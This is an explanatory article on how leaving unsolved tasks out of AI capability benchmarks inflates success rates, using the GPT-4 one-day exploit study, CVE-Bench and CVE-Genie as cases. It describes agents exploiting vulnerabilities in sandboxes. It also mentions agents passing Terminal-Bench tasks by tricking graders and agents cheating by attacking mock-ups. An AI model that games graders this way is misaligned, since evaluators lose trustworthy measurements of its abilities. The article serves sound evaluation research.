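# Selection bias in AI capability evaluations: what happens to success rates when unsolved tasks are left out

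## How leaving out unsolved tasks changes a success rate

Selection bias in AI capability evaluations is the error in a success rate that arises when the tasks used to calculate it differ systematically from those the evaluators set out to test. A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, such as repairing a fault in a program or breaking into a computer. The evaluators collect tasks, run the system on them and publish the share it solved, but they often discard some tasks in the process. Discarding broken tasks makes the result more accurate, but some discarded tasks were only too hard for the people who prepared the test. If the AI system would also have failed those tasks, the published share is higher than the share of the original collection it would have solved.

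### From candidate tasks to a success rate

Many of the evaluations with this problem test agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a command line or a browser. The model issues a command, receives the output and issues another command, until it stops or runs out of time.

Evaluators begin with a subject and often a range of dates, for example all software vulnerabilities of a certain type that a public catalogue listed in one year. The tasks that meet those criteria are the candidate set. For each candidate, the evaluators write instructions, set up the files and programs the agent will use, and choose a grader, the procedure that counts an attempt as a success or a failure. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 widely used benchmarks (published sets of tasks with graders) and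 described the usual kinds of grader. Some compare the agent's answer with a stored string, some run tests on the agent's code or check whether the environment ended up in the right state, and others have a second language model judge the answer.

Graders can be wrong, so careful evaluators also keep a reference solution, a worked answer or program that shows the task can be solved. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) describes two control runs used in Terminal-Bench 3, a large collection of command-line tasks. One executes the reference solution, which the grader should accept, and the other submits an empty solution, which the grader should reject. Graders do sometimes accept empty solutions. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Some of those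 tasks asked for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counted doing nothing as correct.

The remaining tasks form the evaluation set, and the success rate is the share of that set that the agent solves. When the agent gets several attempts, evaluators often report pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so any comparison between kept and dropped tasks has to hold k fixed.

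Most readers take a success rate as evidence about a larger set of real tasks, the target population, rather than about the particular tasks in the evaluation set. The candidate set may already cover only a narrow part of that population. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a case study of CORE-Bench, examines agents that reproduce the results of published research. Its selection rules admitted only work in Python or R that needed less than 45 minutes of computing. According to its limitations section, such criteria "are not representative of all computational reproducibility tasks".

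### Why evaluators drop tasks

Excluded tasks come in four kinds, with different consequences for the rate.

| Kind of excluded task | Why it is missing | Does it belong to the target population? |
|---|---|---|
| Defective | No correct solution can pass, because the answer key, the tests or the environment is wrong | No |
| Impossible in the test environment | A solution exists, but the evaluators' equipment or access does not allow it | Usually yes |
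| Unsolved by the researchers | They tried to solve or reproduce the task and failed | Yes, unless it is also defective |
| Never attempted | The evaluators left it out to save time or money | Yes |

Many evaluation sets leave out tasks because of equipment limits. *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark in computational biology, includes a published study only if its analysis looks feasible within 24 hours on 32 processors with 500 gigabytes of storage. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research, excludes papers that depend on restricted datasets or datasets larger than 300 gigabytes. Neither rule is based on difficulty, but a study that needs a week of computing may well be harder in other respects too, in which case a hardware limit also selects for easier tasks.

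Leaving tasks out to save money distorts a success rate less than other reasons for omitting them, provided that the evaluators choose the subset well. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) examines how closely 10%, 20% or 50% of a benchmark's tasks can reproduce an agent's success rate on the full benchmark, using ten benchmarks of 45 to 607 tasks. A random subset introduces sampling error but no systematic error. Choosing the shortest or cheapest tasks can also bias the success rate.

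Tasks that the researchers could not solve are the troublesome kind. A solvability filter is a rule that keeps a task only if the researchers, or people they hired, could solve or reproduce it. The motive is respectable: without a working solution, the evaluators cannot easily confirm that their grader accepts correct work. But the rule makes a task's place in the evaluation set depend on how hard people found it, and what people find hard an AI system may find hard as well. (Some evaluators filter the other way and keep tasks because models failed them, which pushes rates down.)

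### The size of the bias

Suppose evaluators start with 100 candidate tasks, solve 60 themselves, and drop the other 40. They run an agent on the remaining 60. The agent solves 45, so they report a success rate of 75%. If the agent would have solved 4 of the dropped tasks, its success rate on all 100 would be 49%, and the reported rate is 26 percentage points too high.

The general case needs only a weighted average. Let p be the share of candidates that the evaluators keep, K the agent's success rate on the kept tasks and D its rate on the dropped ones. The rate R on all candidates is

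R = p × K + (1 − p) × D

and subtracting this from the reported rate K gives

K − R = (1 − p) × (K − D).

In the example, the error is 0.40 × (0.75 − 0.10) = 0.26. The error is large only when evaluators drop a large share of the tasks (p) and there is a wide gap between the success rates on the kept tasks (K) and the dropped tasks (D). Evaluators who drop 5 tasks out of 100 cannot inflate their result by more than 5 percentage points, however hard those tasks are. Readers can calculate p if they know how many tasks the evaluators dropped, and K is the published result, but D is usually unknown.

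Statisticians write the same quantity in another form. Give each candidate two marks: S, which is 1 if the agent would solve the task and 0 if not, and I, which is 1 if the evaluators include it and 0 if not. The covariance of S and I, a measure of how far the two marks rise and fall together, is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The average of the product is the share of candidates that are both kept and solved, p × K. The product of the averages is p × R. So Cov(S, I) = p × (K − R), and therefore

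K − R = Cov(S, I) / p.

In the example, the covariance is 0.45 − 0.49 × 0.60 = 0.156, and dividing by 0.60 gives 0.26 again. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives this identity for averages from any selected sample and stresses that it holds exactly, however the sample was selected. He then writes the error as the product of the correlation between inclusion and outcome, the square root of (1 − p)/p, and the standard deviation of the outcome. For the 100 tasks, these are about 0.64, 0.82 and 0.50.

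A correlation of 0.64 is very large by the standards of opinion polling. Meng estimates that in a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election, the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting that support was about −0.005. He calculates that even this would make 2.3 million answers no more accurate than a random sample of about 400 people. In a benchmark of 100 tasks with 60 kept, a correlation that small would shift the success rate by about a fifth of a percentage point, which is too little to matter. A solvability filter can shift the rate much more because it can make inclusion depend much more strongly on difficulty.

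A larger test doesn't remove this bias. With 60 tasks and a rate of 75%, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 86%. If the evaluators start with 1,000 candidates and keep 600 under the same rule, the interval narrows to between 71.5% and 78.5%. The rate on the candidate set is 49% in both cases, which is outside both intervals, so the larger test only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

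Economists met this problem earlier in data such as wages, which surveys can record only for people with jobs. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated it as an error in the statistical model, similar to leaving a relevant variable out of a regression. He proposed a simple estimator to correct the bias and applied it to a model of women's labour supply. Corrections of this type need a model of how cases got into the sample, and readers have no data to fit one if evaluators publish nothing about the tasks they dropped.

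Papers occasionally measure D. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) built a coding benchmark by selecting 381 of 1,229 existing tasks. It kept tasks whose descriptions contained several types of information, such as the desired behaviour and the steps to reproduce a fault, regardless of whether anyone could solve them, then removed 22 more in quality control. On the original versions of the tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 53.9% of those kept and 63.0% of those dropped. By the formula, the bias is 0.69 × (53.9 − 63.0), or about −6.3 points, so the selection lowered the success rate from roughly 60.2% on the whole pool to 53.9%.

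Kim and colleagues take this comparison as a sign that their selection is not biased, because the kept tasks are no easier than the rest, but in the sense used here it is biased downward. This does little harm to their main result, which compares different wordings of the same tasks. It does show that readers cannot assume the direction of the error without knowing the selection rule.

### Worst-case bounds

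Even when D is unknown, p and K limit how far the reported rate can be from the rate on the candidate set. The candidate-set rate is p × K if the agent would fail every excluded task, and p × K + (1 − p) if it would solve every one. For the 100 tasks, these bounds are 45% and 85%, and the example's 49% is near the bottom of that range. The distance between the bounds always equals the share of excluded tasks, which here is 40 percentage points.

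*Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) states this result for the probability of any event when some outcomes are missing. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) dates the systematic study of such methods to Manski's work from 1989 on. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) traces the idea back further, to a 1954 suggestion by the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey for surveys in which some people do not respond. Cochran later played the suggestion down because the resulting error margins were too large to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also records this complaint.

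A range from 45% to 85% is of little use for ranking two agents, but narrowing it requires an assumption. Applying the 75% success rate from the tasks with results to all 100 candidates assumes that the other results are "missing at random", meaning that whether a result is missing has nothing to do with what it would have been. Manski considers this rarely credible outside an ideal randomized experiment. It is especially hard to defend when people dropped tasks because they could not solve them.

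If we assume the agent does no better on the dropped tasks than on the kept ones, the upper bound falls from 85% to 75%, and the range becomes 45% to 75%. That assumption seems a reasonable guess for a solvability filter, but it would have been false for the *RealSWE* selection. Stronger assumptions can narrow the range, but they make the inference less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

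### When there is no inflation

The formula gives zero when K equals D, meaning the dropped tasks are as easy for the AI system as the kept ones. Dropping tasks at random produces this on average, and dropping them because of an accident unrelated to difficulty might too, such as a lost software licence that made an arbitrary group of tasks unusable.

The reported rate can also be right if the dropped tasks should never have counted. If all 40 are defective, no correct solution to them can pass, so they don't measure the agent's ability. The target population contains only tasks that have a solution, and the correct rate is then 75%. The 45% rate is far too low because it counts the 40 broken tasks as failures by the agent.

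In practice, the excluded tasks are likely to include both defective and valid ones. Suppose that 10 of the 40 excluded tasks are defective and that the agent would solve 4 of the other 30. The correct denominator is then 90, and the success rate is 49 out of 90, or 54%. The worst-case bounds become 50% and 83%. If nobody knows how many of the 40 are defective, the bounds stay at 45% and 85%.

### Why a failure does not reveal its cause

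Hard tasks have to be separated from defective ones, but a failure to solve a task doesn't show which kind it is. Researchers who give up after two days may have lacked the skill or the time. The answer key may also have been wrong, or the task may have needed a version of a program that is no longer available. In each case, the task is recorded as unsolved. Success is more informative, because one honest solution that passes the grader shows that the task is solvable.

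Lue Chee Lip and colleagues worked out how much evidence it takes to sort unsolved tasks. They examined 125 Terminal-Bench tasks that no agent had passed in an honest, ordinary attempt. For 78 of them, the reference solution had passed every recorded run, technical breakdowns did not cause most of the failures, and there was no firm evidence that an agent could pass by tricking the grader. The reference solution failed in 14 tasks, breakdowns of the test equipment caused most of the failures in 8, and 4 could be passed only by tricking the grader. There was not enough evidence to classify the other 21.

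Two of these tasks have a success rate of 0% for different reasons, which the score doesn't distinguish. Agents failed the first in all 33 trials, although its reference solution worked. All 18 attempts at the second ended in a technical breakdown before the agent had done any substantial work.

Low success rates also did not separate hard tasks from faulty ones among rejected submissions. Agents passed 17% of the time on tasks that reviewers rejected as ambiguous, 18% on those rejected for broken or unstable setups, and 10% on those rejected because they were too hard or their tests fitted one particular solution too closely.

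These failures were by agents, and failures by researchers are, if anything, harder to interpret. Terminal-Bench tasks came with reference solutions that an auditor could run. When researchers cannot solve a task and nobody else has supplied a solution, an auditor cannot make that check, and the task belongs with the 21 whose status is open. The check is also imperfect. Of the 78 tasks that look hard, 53 rely on a single recorded run of the reference solution. A task whose reference solution fails is not necessarily defective, since another solution might pass.

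### What a solvability filter hides

A solvability filter can also hide how capable stronger agents are. Suppose two stronger agents both solve all 60 kept tasks, but one would solve none of the 40 dropped tasks and the other would solve 30. Both score 100% on the evaluation set, although their success rates on the candidate set would be 60% and 90%. A test that includes only tasks researchers can solve cannot show whether an AI system can solve harder ones, so an agent with a perfect score may be about as capable as the researchers or far more capable.

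Some tasks are not subject to this limit because examiners can grade them without knowing a solution. In many hacking exercises, the organisers place a secret string where only a successful intruder can read it, then check whether the submitted string matches. Software can also do the grading. A proof checker verifies each step of a formal proof, and a monitoring program can confirm that an attack has made a server crash. For a question with a numerical answer, however, somebody must already have worked the answer out. Coding tasks drawn from the history of public software fall in between. The researchers need not solve them, but a programmer once did, and that programmer's repair serves as the reference solution.

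With this kind of grader, the evaluators could keep all 100 candidates. The agent solves 45 of the 60 tasks the researchers solved and 4 of the 40 they did not. If the grader is sound, those 4 successes prove that the tasks are solvable and that the agent can solve tasks the researchers could not. The other 36 may be defective or just too hard for the agent. The agent's success rate is 49% if none of them is defective, and 77% (49 of 64) if all of them are and they are excluded.

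## The 2024 study in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of known vulnerabilities

In April 2024, four computer scientists at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign reported that an agent running on GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship model, had exploited 87% of the known software flaws they gave it. The percentage is based on 15 flaws, 14 of which had first passed a solvability filter.

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) studied vulnerabilities that were already public. A vulnerability is a fault in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers did not intend, and an exploit is a working way to take advantage of it. Researchers usually tell the maker about a vulnerability before making it public. Many vulnerabilities then get a number and a short description in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, whose entries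 are called CVEs. Owners of affected systems often install the fix late. Until they do, the flaw is a one-day vulnerability, which attackers can read about and still find in those systems.

Newer models have overtaken GPT-4. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits across 18 recent Firefox security patches. The 2024 result is now mainly interesting for how the researchers arrived at their percentage.

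### The test

Fourteen of the 15 vulnerabilities came from the CVE catalogue, two of them from a single entry. The researchers added the fifteenth, a database attack called ACIDRain, because of its complexity and severity. Most of the 15 affect web applications, but the set also includes vulnerabilities in a Python package and a program for managing containers (software packaged with what it needs to run). Eight were rated high or critical in severity.

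The agent consisted of only 91 lines of code. It could browse and search the web, use a command line, edit files and run programs, and the researchers instructed it to be creative and not give up. For each task, they gave it the CVE description and a target set up in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an attack harms nobody. They then judged by hand whether it had succeeded.

GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities at least once in five attempts, a pass@5 of 86.7%. Its individual attempts succeeded 40% of the time. The other nine models, GPT-3.5 and eight open-source ones, exploited none of the vulnerabilities. Two open-source vulnerability scanners also exploited none, although the researchers could not run them on several of the tasks.

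GPT-4 exploited 87% of the vulnerabilities at least once in five attempts, but only 40% of its individual attempts succeeded (30 of 75 across the 15 tasks). An attacker who gets a single try should therefore expect a 40% success rate, rather than the 87% for one who can try five times without being noticed. Most retellings leave out this difference, which is unrelated to selection.

When Fang and colleagues withheld the CVE description, so that the agent had to find the flaw as well as exploit it, GPT-4 succeeded on 1 of 15 tasks (7%). It identified the right flaw in 5 of the 15 (33.3%). For vulnerabilities published after GPT-4's training data ended, they report that it identified the right flaw in 55.6% of cases. There were 11 of these vulnerabilities, and no whole number out of 11 gives 55.6%, but 5 out of 9 does. GPT-4 had exploited nine of the 11 when given the description, so the two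 it failed to exploit may have been left out of the denominator.

### The selection step

Fang and colleagues say the 14 catalogue entries remained after "filtering out CVEs we could not reproduce". In the introduction, they explain that this meant leaving out closed-source software, whose code is not public. In the dataset section, they add that many open-source vulnerabilities are also hard to reproduce, for three other reasons.

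| Reason for exclusion | What it prevents the researchers from doing | Would it also hamper the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed source | Obtaining and installing the vulnerable version | Not necessarily: a real target is already running, though an attacker may miss the source code |
| Unspecified dependencies | Rebuilding the program with the right versions of the other software it needs | Not necessarily, for the same reason |
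| Broken containers | Starting the packaged copy of the program | Probably not |
| Underspecified description | Working out what the flaw is and how to reach it | Yes, because the agent works from the same description |

The first three are mostly obstacles to building a test. An attacker doesn't have to install the vulnerable program, because the company that runs it has already installed it and all its dependencies. These tasks were impossible in the researchers' environment, but elsewhere an agent might have done as well on them as on the rest, or somewhat worse if software that is hard to install is also hard to attack.

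A vague description is different because it takes away the agent's main source of information, and the study itself shows how much that matters: without any description, GPT-4's rate fell from 87% to 7%. A poor description is still better than none, so the loss on a vaguely described flaw would presumably be smaller. One of GPT-4's two failures may also be a case of this. The detailed description of that vulnerability, in a monitoring program called Hertzbeat, was in Chinese, and Fang and colleagues suggest that this confused an agent with English instructions. (The other failure was on a website whose menus the agent could not operate.)

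All four reasons could apply to a real vulnerability, so nothing suggests that the filter mainly removed defective tasks. Some dropped CVEs may have been wrong or impossible to exploit, but the researchers do not claim this. They also do not say how many CVEs they dropped, either for each reason or in total.

### What the missing count could do to the 87%

Without that count, nobody can calculate the worst-case bounds, so this table uses hypothetical counts of 15 and 45 dropped vulnerabilities.

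| Vulnerabilities dropped | Candidate set | Rate if the agent would fail all of them | Rate if it would exploit all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 87% | 87% |
| 15 (hypothetical) | 30 | 43% | 93% |
| 45 (hypothetical) | 60 | 22% | 97% |

It is extreme to assume that GPT-4 would have failed on every dropped CVE. Suppose instead that the researchers dropped 15 CVEs, all for poor descriptions, and that GPT-4 would have done as badly on them as it did when given no description. It would have exploited one of them, making its overall success rate 14 out of 30, or 47%.

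The same uncertainty affects the study's cost comparison. An attempt cost $3.52 on average, which at a 40% success rate comes to $8.80 per successful exploit. Fang and colleagues compared this with $25 for a human expert, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour. If the test had included 15 more vulnerabilities and every attempt on them had failed at the same cost, each successful exploit would have cost $17.60. With 45 more, it would have cost $35.20, which is more than the $25 for the expert, although the expert would probably also have needed more than half an hour for each of the extra vulnerabilities.

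With only 15 tasks, chance also matters. The exact 95% binomial interval for 13 successes out of 15 runs from 59.5% to 98.3%. If the true rate were 59.5%, the agent would succeed on 13 or more tasks only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 98.3%, 13 or fewer successes would be equally rare. The calculation treats the tasks as independent random draws from the population of interest, but Fang and colleagues did not draw them at random, and the interval doesn't account for how they chose them. If they had left out seven vulnerabilities that the agent would have failed to exploit, its success rate on the full candidate set would be 13 out of 22, or 59.1%, which is below the interval.

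### How the figure spread

The study's abstract gives the number of vulnerabilities but does not mention the filter. On 18 April 2024, Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* opened by claiming that GPT-4 agents can exploit "most public vulnerabilities affecting real-world systems today". The article later describes the 15 test cases, but not how the researchers chose them. The headline of Gregory's article for IBM, *ChatGPT 4 can exploit 87% of one-day vulnerabilities*, also generalised from the sample to all one-day vulnerabilities. Even ITPro's sceptical article, *AI's use as a hacking tool has been overhyped*, repeated the 86.7% figure without mentioning the filter.

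The OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry titled *GPT-4 Demonstrated Capable of Autonomously Exploiting Real-World Security Vulnerabilities* (2024). Its AI-generated summary reports "an 87% success rate" without mentioning the filter or the number of tasks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) is more precise, giving the figure as 87% of "a dataset of one-day CVEs", but it doesn't mention the filter either.

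Gregory later had doubts and interviewed Shanchieh Yang, director of research at the Rochester Institute of Technology's Global Cybersecurity Institute. In Gregory (2024), Yang says the 87% figure may be an overstatement because it depends on the kind of system attacked and how many times the researchers tried. He says that, as a reviewer, he would reject the claim because it generalises too much.

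### Rohlf's objections

The most detailed criticism came from a security researcher, Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. One of his objections concerns the selection of vulnerabilities. Thousands of CVEs appear every year, he writes, and anyone who has developed exploits knows how hard it is to rebuild old software and undocumented configurations. He suspects that the "ease of reproducibility" of the chosen vulnerabilities is a central reason the result can mislead. He does not estimate the size of the effect, which would have required the list of dropped CVEs.

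Fang and colleagues' 13 successes support their paper's title, because they prove that a GPT-4 agent could exploit some real one-day vulnerabilities, however many tasks were dropped. GPT-4's lead over the other nine models on these tasks also stands, because all ten faced the same 15. The researchers had to leave out vulnerabilities they couldn't reproduce in a sandbox, since testing those would have meant attacking somebody's live system. But because of those omissions, the 87% can't be treated as the success rate for one-day vulnerabilities in general.

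Rohlf's main argument is a separate one, that GPT-4 may have found and adapted other people's exploits instead of writing its own. The agent could search the web, and Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the vulnerabilities, most of them only a few lines long and linked from the US government's vulnerability database. In a single informal trial, he also gave GPT-4 a CVE description without internet access, and it failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits contain. Fang and colleagues published neither the agent's code nor its output, and they withheld the prompt at OpenAI's request, so outsiders could not check whether the agent had written its own exploits. The Stack, a technology news site that covered the dispute, wrote to the lead author and got no reply.

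Testing a full set of 15 randomly chosen CVEs would not have answered this objection, which applies to any CVE with a public exploit. How much the objection matters depends on what the result is meant to show. Real attackers can search the web too. Koshy (2024), who had recommended Rohlf's post as excellent, replied on a security mailing list that what counts is how fast attackers exploit a flaw compared with how fast defenders patch it. On that view, an agent that quickly finds and runs someone else's exploit is dangerous even if it invents nothing. But its success would be poor evidence that GPT-4 could devise an attack from a description alone, which is how many readers understood the result.

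The two objections may also reinforce each other. A public exploit makes a vulnerability easier for researchers to reproduce and easier to exploit for an agent that can look it up. If CVEs with public exploits were more likely to pass the filter, the sample was tilted towards those on which a searching agent does best. Checking this would require the list of dropped CVEs.

### The follow-up study

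The researchers come closest to an answer in their next study, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2026), with Fang, Bindu, Gupta and Kang all among the authors. It tests a team of agents in which one explores a website and plans, another assigns the work, and specialists try particular kinds of attack. The team gets no description of the flaw, to imitate a zero-day vulnerability, which the system's owner does not yet know about. The researchers made sure that the agents did not look up the vulnerabilities with search engines, but they gave each agent five or six documents from the web. With GPT-4, the team succeeded on 42% of the vulnerabilities within five attempts and in 18% of single attempts.

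This partly answers Rohlf's point about search. It also supports the idea that success depends heavily on the descriptions. In the first study, GPT-4 had the CVE description and exploited a flaw in alf.io, a ticket-reservation system. The later team failed to exploit the same flaw because it depends on an address that appears nowhere on the website.

Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues applied a stricter selection rule, including "only vulnerabilities that we can exploit manually" so that others could reproduce the benchmark. They note that some flaws cannot be replicated once the required version of a package is no longer officially available. They also wanted web vulnerabilities with a clear trigger, partly because many others need complex environments. Fourteen vulnerabilities met all the criteria, and the number that did not is again missing. Reproducing exploits takes specialised expertise,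 according to *CVE-Bench*, a benchmark of web vulnerabilities, so under a rule like this the choice of vulnerabilities depends on the skills of whoever builds the test.

Four of the 14 vulnerabilities had already appeared in the first study, where GPT-4 exploited all four. The 14 do not include the other seven from that study that postdate GPT-4's training data, among them the two that GPT-4 failed to exploit. This is only weak evidence of selection bias, because four picked at random from those 11 would all be successes 38% of the time, and at least two of the seven could not have qualified because they were not web vulnerabilities.

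The set of vulnerabilities also changed between versions of the follow-up. *AutoPentest* (2025), a later study of hacking agents, describes the team's test as covering 15 vulnerabilities with a success rate of 53% (8 out of 15). Removing one task from that set could lower the rate to 50% (7 out of 14), but not to 42%, so other tasks, the agents' runs or the grading must have changed as well.

In their limitations section, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on open-source web software "may result in a biased sample of vulnerabilities". They do not mention the same risk for their rule of including only vulnerabilities they could exploit by hand.

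## How many published vulnerabilities researchers can reproduce

Neither of the two Illinois exploit studies gives the number of vulnerabilities the researchers failed to reproduce, nor does CVE-Bench, a larger benchmark from the same university. Other researchers have since measured how often people and AI systems can reproduce published vulnerabilities, and their results allow a rough estimate of how many vulnerabilities CVE-Bench left out.

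### How CVE-Bench chose its 40 vulnerabilities

*CVE-Bench* considered all CVEs published between 1 May and 14 June 2024 and focused on those rated critical, meaning a score of at least 9 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. It kept only vulnerabilities in free and open-source web applications. It then excluded those that exist on a single platform, such as Windows, and finally those "that we could not reproduce", which left 40.

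The first three rules and the severity threshold define the subject of the test, which is critical, platform-independent flaws in open-source web applications. The last rule is a solvability filter, and the researchers don't say how many candidates it removed when describing the selection. Later versions of the benchmark changed the grading. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), a study of hacking agents that improve themselves during an attack, version 2.0 fixed problems with the test's validity, and version 2.1 replaced one of the attacks that count as a success.

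To reproduce a vulnerability, the team had to install the affected software and write a working exploit. If somebody had published a proof of concept (a short program or input that triggers the flaw), they worked from that. Otherwise they used the description and any patch, so they had the least information when the description lacked detail and there was no patch. Each vulnerability typically took 5 to 24 person-hours, or 200 to 960 for all 40.

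### From 13% to 90% on CVE-Bench

The original test used three agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o, with up to 30 steps per attempt and five attempts per task. Depending on the setting, the agents either received the CVE description or had to find a flaw themselves. An attempt succeeded if it achieved any of eight goals, such as crashing the website or logging in as its administrator.

The published results for *CVE-Bench* conflict. The body of the paper's first version gives a best success rate of 13% without a description of the vulnerability and 25% with one, but its introduction gives 13% as the best rate with the description. The abstract of the 2025 conference version also gives 13%, without specifying whether the description was provided. *CyberEvolver* lists at most 10% without the description and 12.5% with it in its table of past results. Five successes in 40 tasks make 12.5%, which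 rounds to 13%, so the best rate with the description is probably 13% rather than 25%.

The agents did badly on tasks that people had already solved. The filter only guarantees that a skilled team can exploit each flaw with many hours of work and, in some cases, somebody else's proof of concept. The agents, by contrast, spent an average of about four minutes to an hour on each task, depending on the agent and the setting. Some explored too little or misused their tools, and one kept scanning for open ports although its instructions named the right port.

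A solvability filter also can't inflate a low score by many percentage points. The error is largest if the agent would fail every dropped task, and it then equals the dropped share times the reported rate. If CVE-Bench dropped half its candidates, a score of 12.5% would be at most about 6 percentage points too high, while a score of 90% could be 45 points too high.

Scores have since reached that level. VentureBeat reported 87% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex and a slightly lower score for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. *CyberEvolver* lists 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex, a figure from the February 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model). That result is for version 1.0 of the benchmark, released before the grading fixes, so some of the successes may be grading errors.

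*CyberEvolver* also refers to an evaluation on version 1.0 that used only 34 of the 40 tasks, leaving out 15% of the set. A score of 90% on those 34 tasks could correspond to anything from 76.5% to 91.5% on all 40. The omission would matter most if the missing tasks were applications with many connected parts, which are harder to host and may also be harder to attack. The partial run would then filter the tasks a second time, after the benchmark's builders had already done so.

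### What people can reproduce with enough time

How many candidate vulnerabilities a team drops depends on how hard it tries to reproduce them. The best evidence comes from *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities* (Mu, Cuevas and colleagues, 2018), which measured how often experienced analysts could reproduce published flaws. The study used a random sample of 300 CVE entries from 2001 to 2017, all about memory errors in Linux software. A memory error lets an attacker crash a program or take control of it by corrupting the data it holds in memory. The study also included 80 flaws without CVE numbers from a public archive of exploits. Twelve of the 380 had no available source code, which left 368. The experiments took 3,600 hours, or about ten hours per vulnerability.

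The analysts followed a fixed procedure so that the results would depend more on the published information than on individual skill. They first worked from a single report on a popular security website and reproduced between 4.5% and 43.8% of the vulnerabilities, depending on the website. They then pooled everything they could find, including 4,694 web pages linked directly or indirectly from the CVE entries, and filled obvious gaps with common sense, which raised the rate to 54.9%. Finally, they debugged the remaining cases by hand, guessed at missing details and used hints from reports of similar flaws, which raised the rate to 95.9%.

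For 95.1% of the vulnerabilities, even the pooled information lacked at least one item the analysts needed. They could often guess the operating system or the installation options, but they had much more trouble when the reports didn't explain how to trigger the flaw (26.4% of cases) or didn't include a proof of concept (11.7%).

The analysts had reproduced about 202 vulnerabilities before the final stage and 353 after it. If they had built a benchmark from this sample before the final stage and left out unsolved tasks, they would have dropped 166 vulnerabilities. At least 151 of those (91%) were valid tasks, since the analysts reproduced them in the final stage. The other 15 could be defective or just very hard.

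Mu and colleagues' results may not apply to the web applications in CVE-Bench. Triggering a memory error usually crashes one program, whereas a web application may need a database and other services before anyone can attack it. About a fifth of their sample also came from an archive of exploits, so somebody had already written an exploit for each of those vulnerabilities. They tested no AI system, so their study shows how many tasks a filter might remove but not how an agent would have done on them.

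### Keeping the failures in the count

If an AI system tries to reproduce the vulnerabilities itself, the filter is unnecessary, because failed attempts count in the results. *CVE-Genie* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses several groups of AI agents to do this. One group installs the vulnerable software, another writes an exploit, and a third writes a program to check that the exploit works. Other agents review each stage for cheating, such as attacking a mock-up instead of the real software. The system reproduced 428 of 841 CVEs (51%) in up to three runs, with limits of $5 and 45 minutes per CVE.

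The success rate still includes the other 413 vulnerabilities, which were not reproduced. For 198 of them, all three runs ran out of money or time. Seven needed Windows, macOS or Microsoft's web server, so they could not run on the researchers' Linux machine. Shaikh (2026) later reused the data in *FORGE* and also counted 110 failures to set up the software and 52 other technical errors. Many of the failures therefore came from building the test rather than from attacking the software.

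Ullah and colleagues checked random samples of 50 reported successes and 50 reported failures by hand. All 50 successes were genuine, but in 12 of the failures the system had written a correct exploit and then rejected it because its agents had not documented enough proof. If the same share holds for all 413 failures, about 99 more CVEs were successes and the true rate is about 63%. The uncertainty range is roughly 57% to 70% because only 50 failures were checked. Keeping failures in the denominator prevents selection bias, but the measured success rate will still be too low if the checker rejects correct exploits.

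The 841 CVEs were selected for having publicly available source code. Ullah and colleagues say they took every such CVE published between June 2024 and May 2025, without filtering by operating system, programming language or type of flaw. They compared this set with all CVEs from the same period. In both groups, about 55% belonged to the 25 most dangerous categories of weakness, and about half had no public proof of concept. They conclude that requiring source code introduces no systematic bias on those two points.

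The total of 841 is surprisingly small, though, equal to about 2% of the more than 40,000 CVEs that the US government's vulnerability database recorded in 2025. CVE-Bench found 40 reproducible vulnerabilities in 45 days, counting only critical flaws in open-source web applications. At that pace, this one category would supply more than 300 a year, so the search for source code probably missed many eligible CVEs. If it mostly found well-documented projects whose CVE entries link to the code, the 51% could still be too high for open-source software in general, and it can't be used to estimate the rate for closed-source software.

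The 87% study left open whether public exploits tilt a filtered sample towards easy cases, and these data offer some evidence. About 49% of the 841 CVEs had no public proof of concept, compared with 46% of the 428 that the system reproduced. These percentages imply a success rate of about 54% with a proof of concept and 48% without. The difference was modest overall but much larger for some kinds of flaw. Among flaws that let an attacker bypass a login, the system reproduced all of those with a proof of concept and 36% of those without.

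One of the paper's smaller experiments does leave out unsolved tasks. To find out which information the system needed, Ullah and colleagues picked 15 CVEs that it had reproduced consistently, so its baseline was 15 out of 15 by construction. With only the CVE description, it reproduced 9. The 100% baseline is fine for measuring that drop, but it would be misleading as a measure of ability. The same problem could arise on a larger scale if the pipeline is used to build benchmarks for AI systems, as Ullah and colleagues suggest. A benchmark made from the 428 successes would contain only vulnerabilities that one AI system had already exploited, and that system would score close to 100% on it.

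### What a filter would have added

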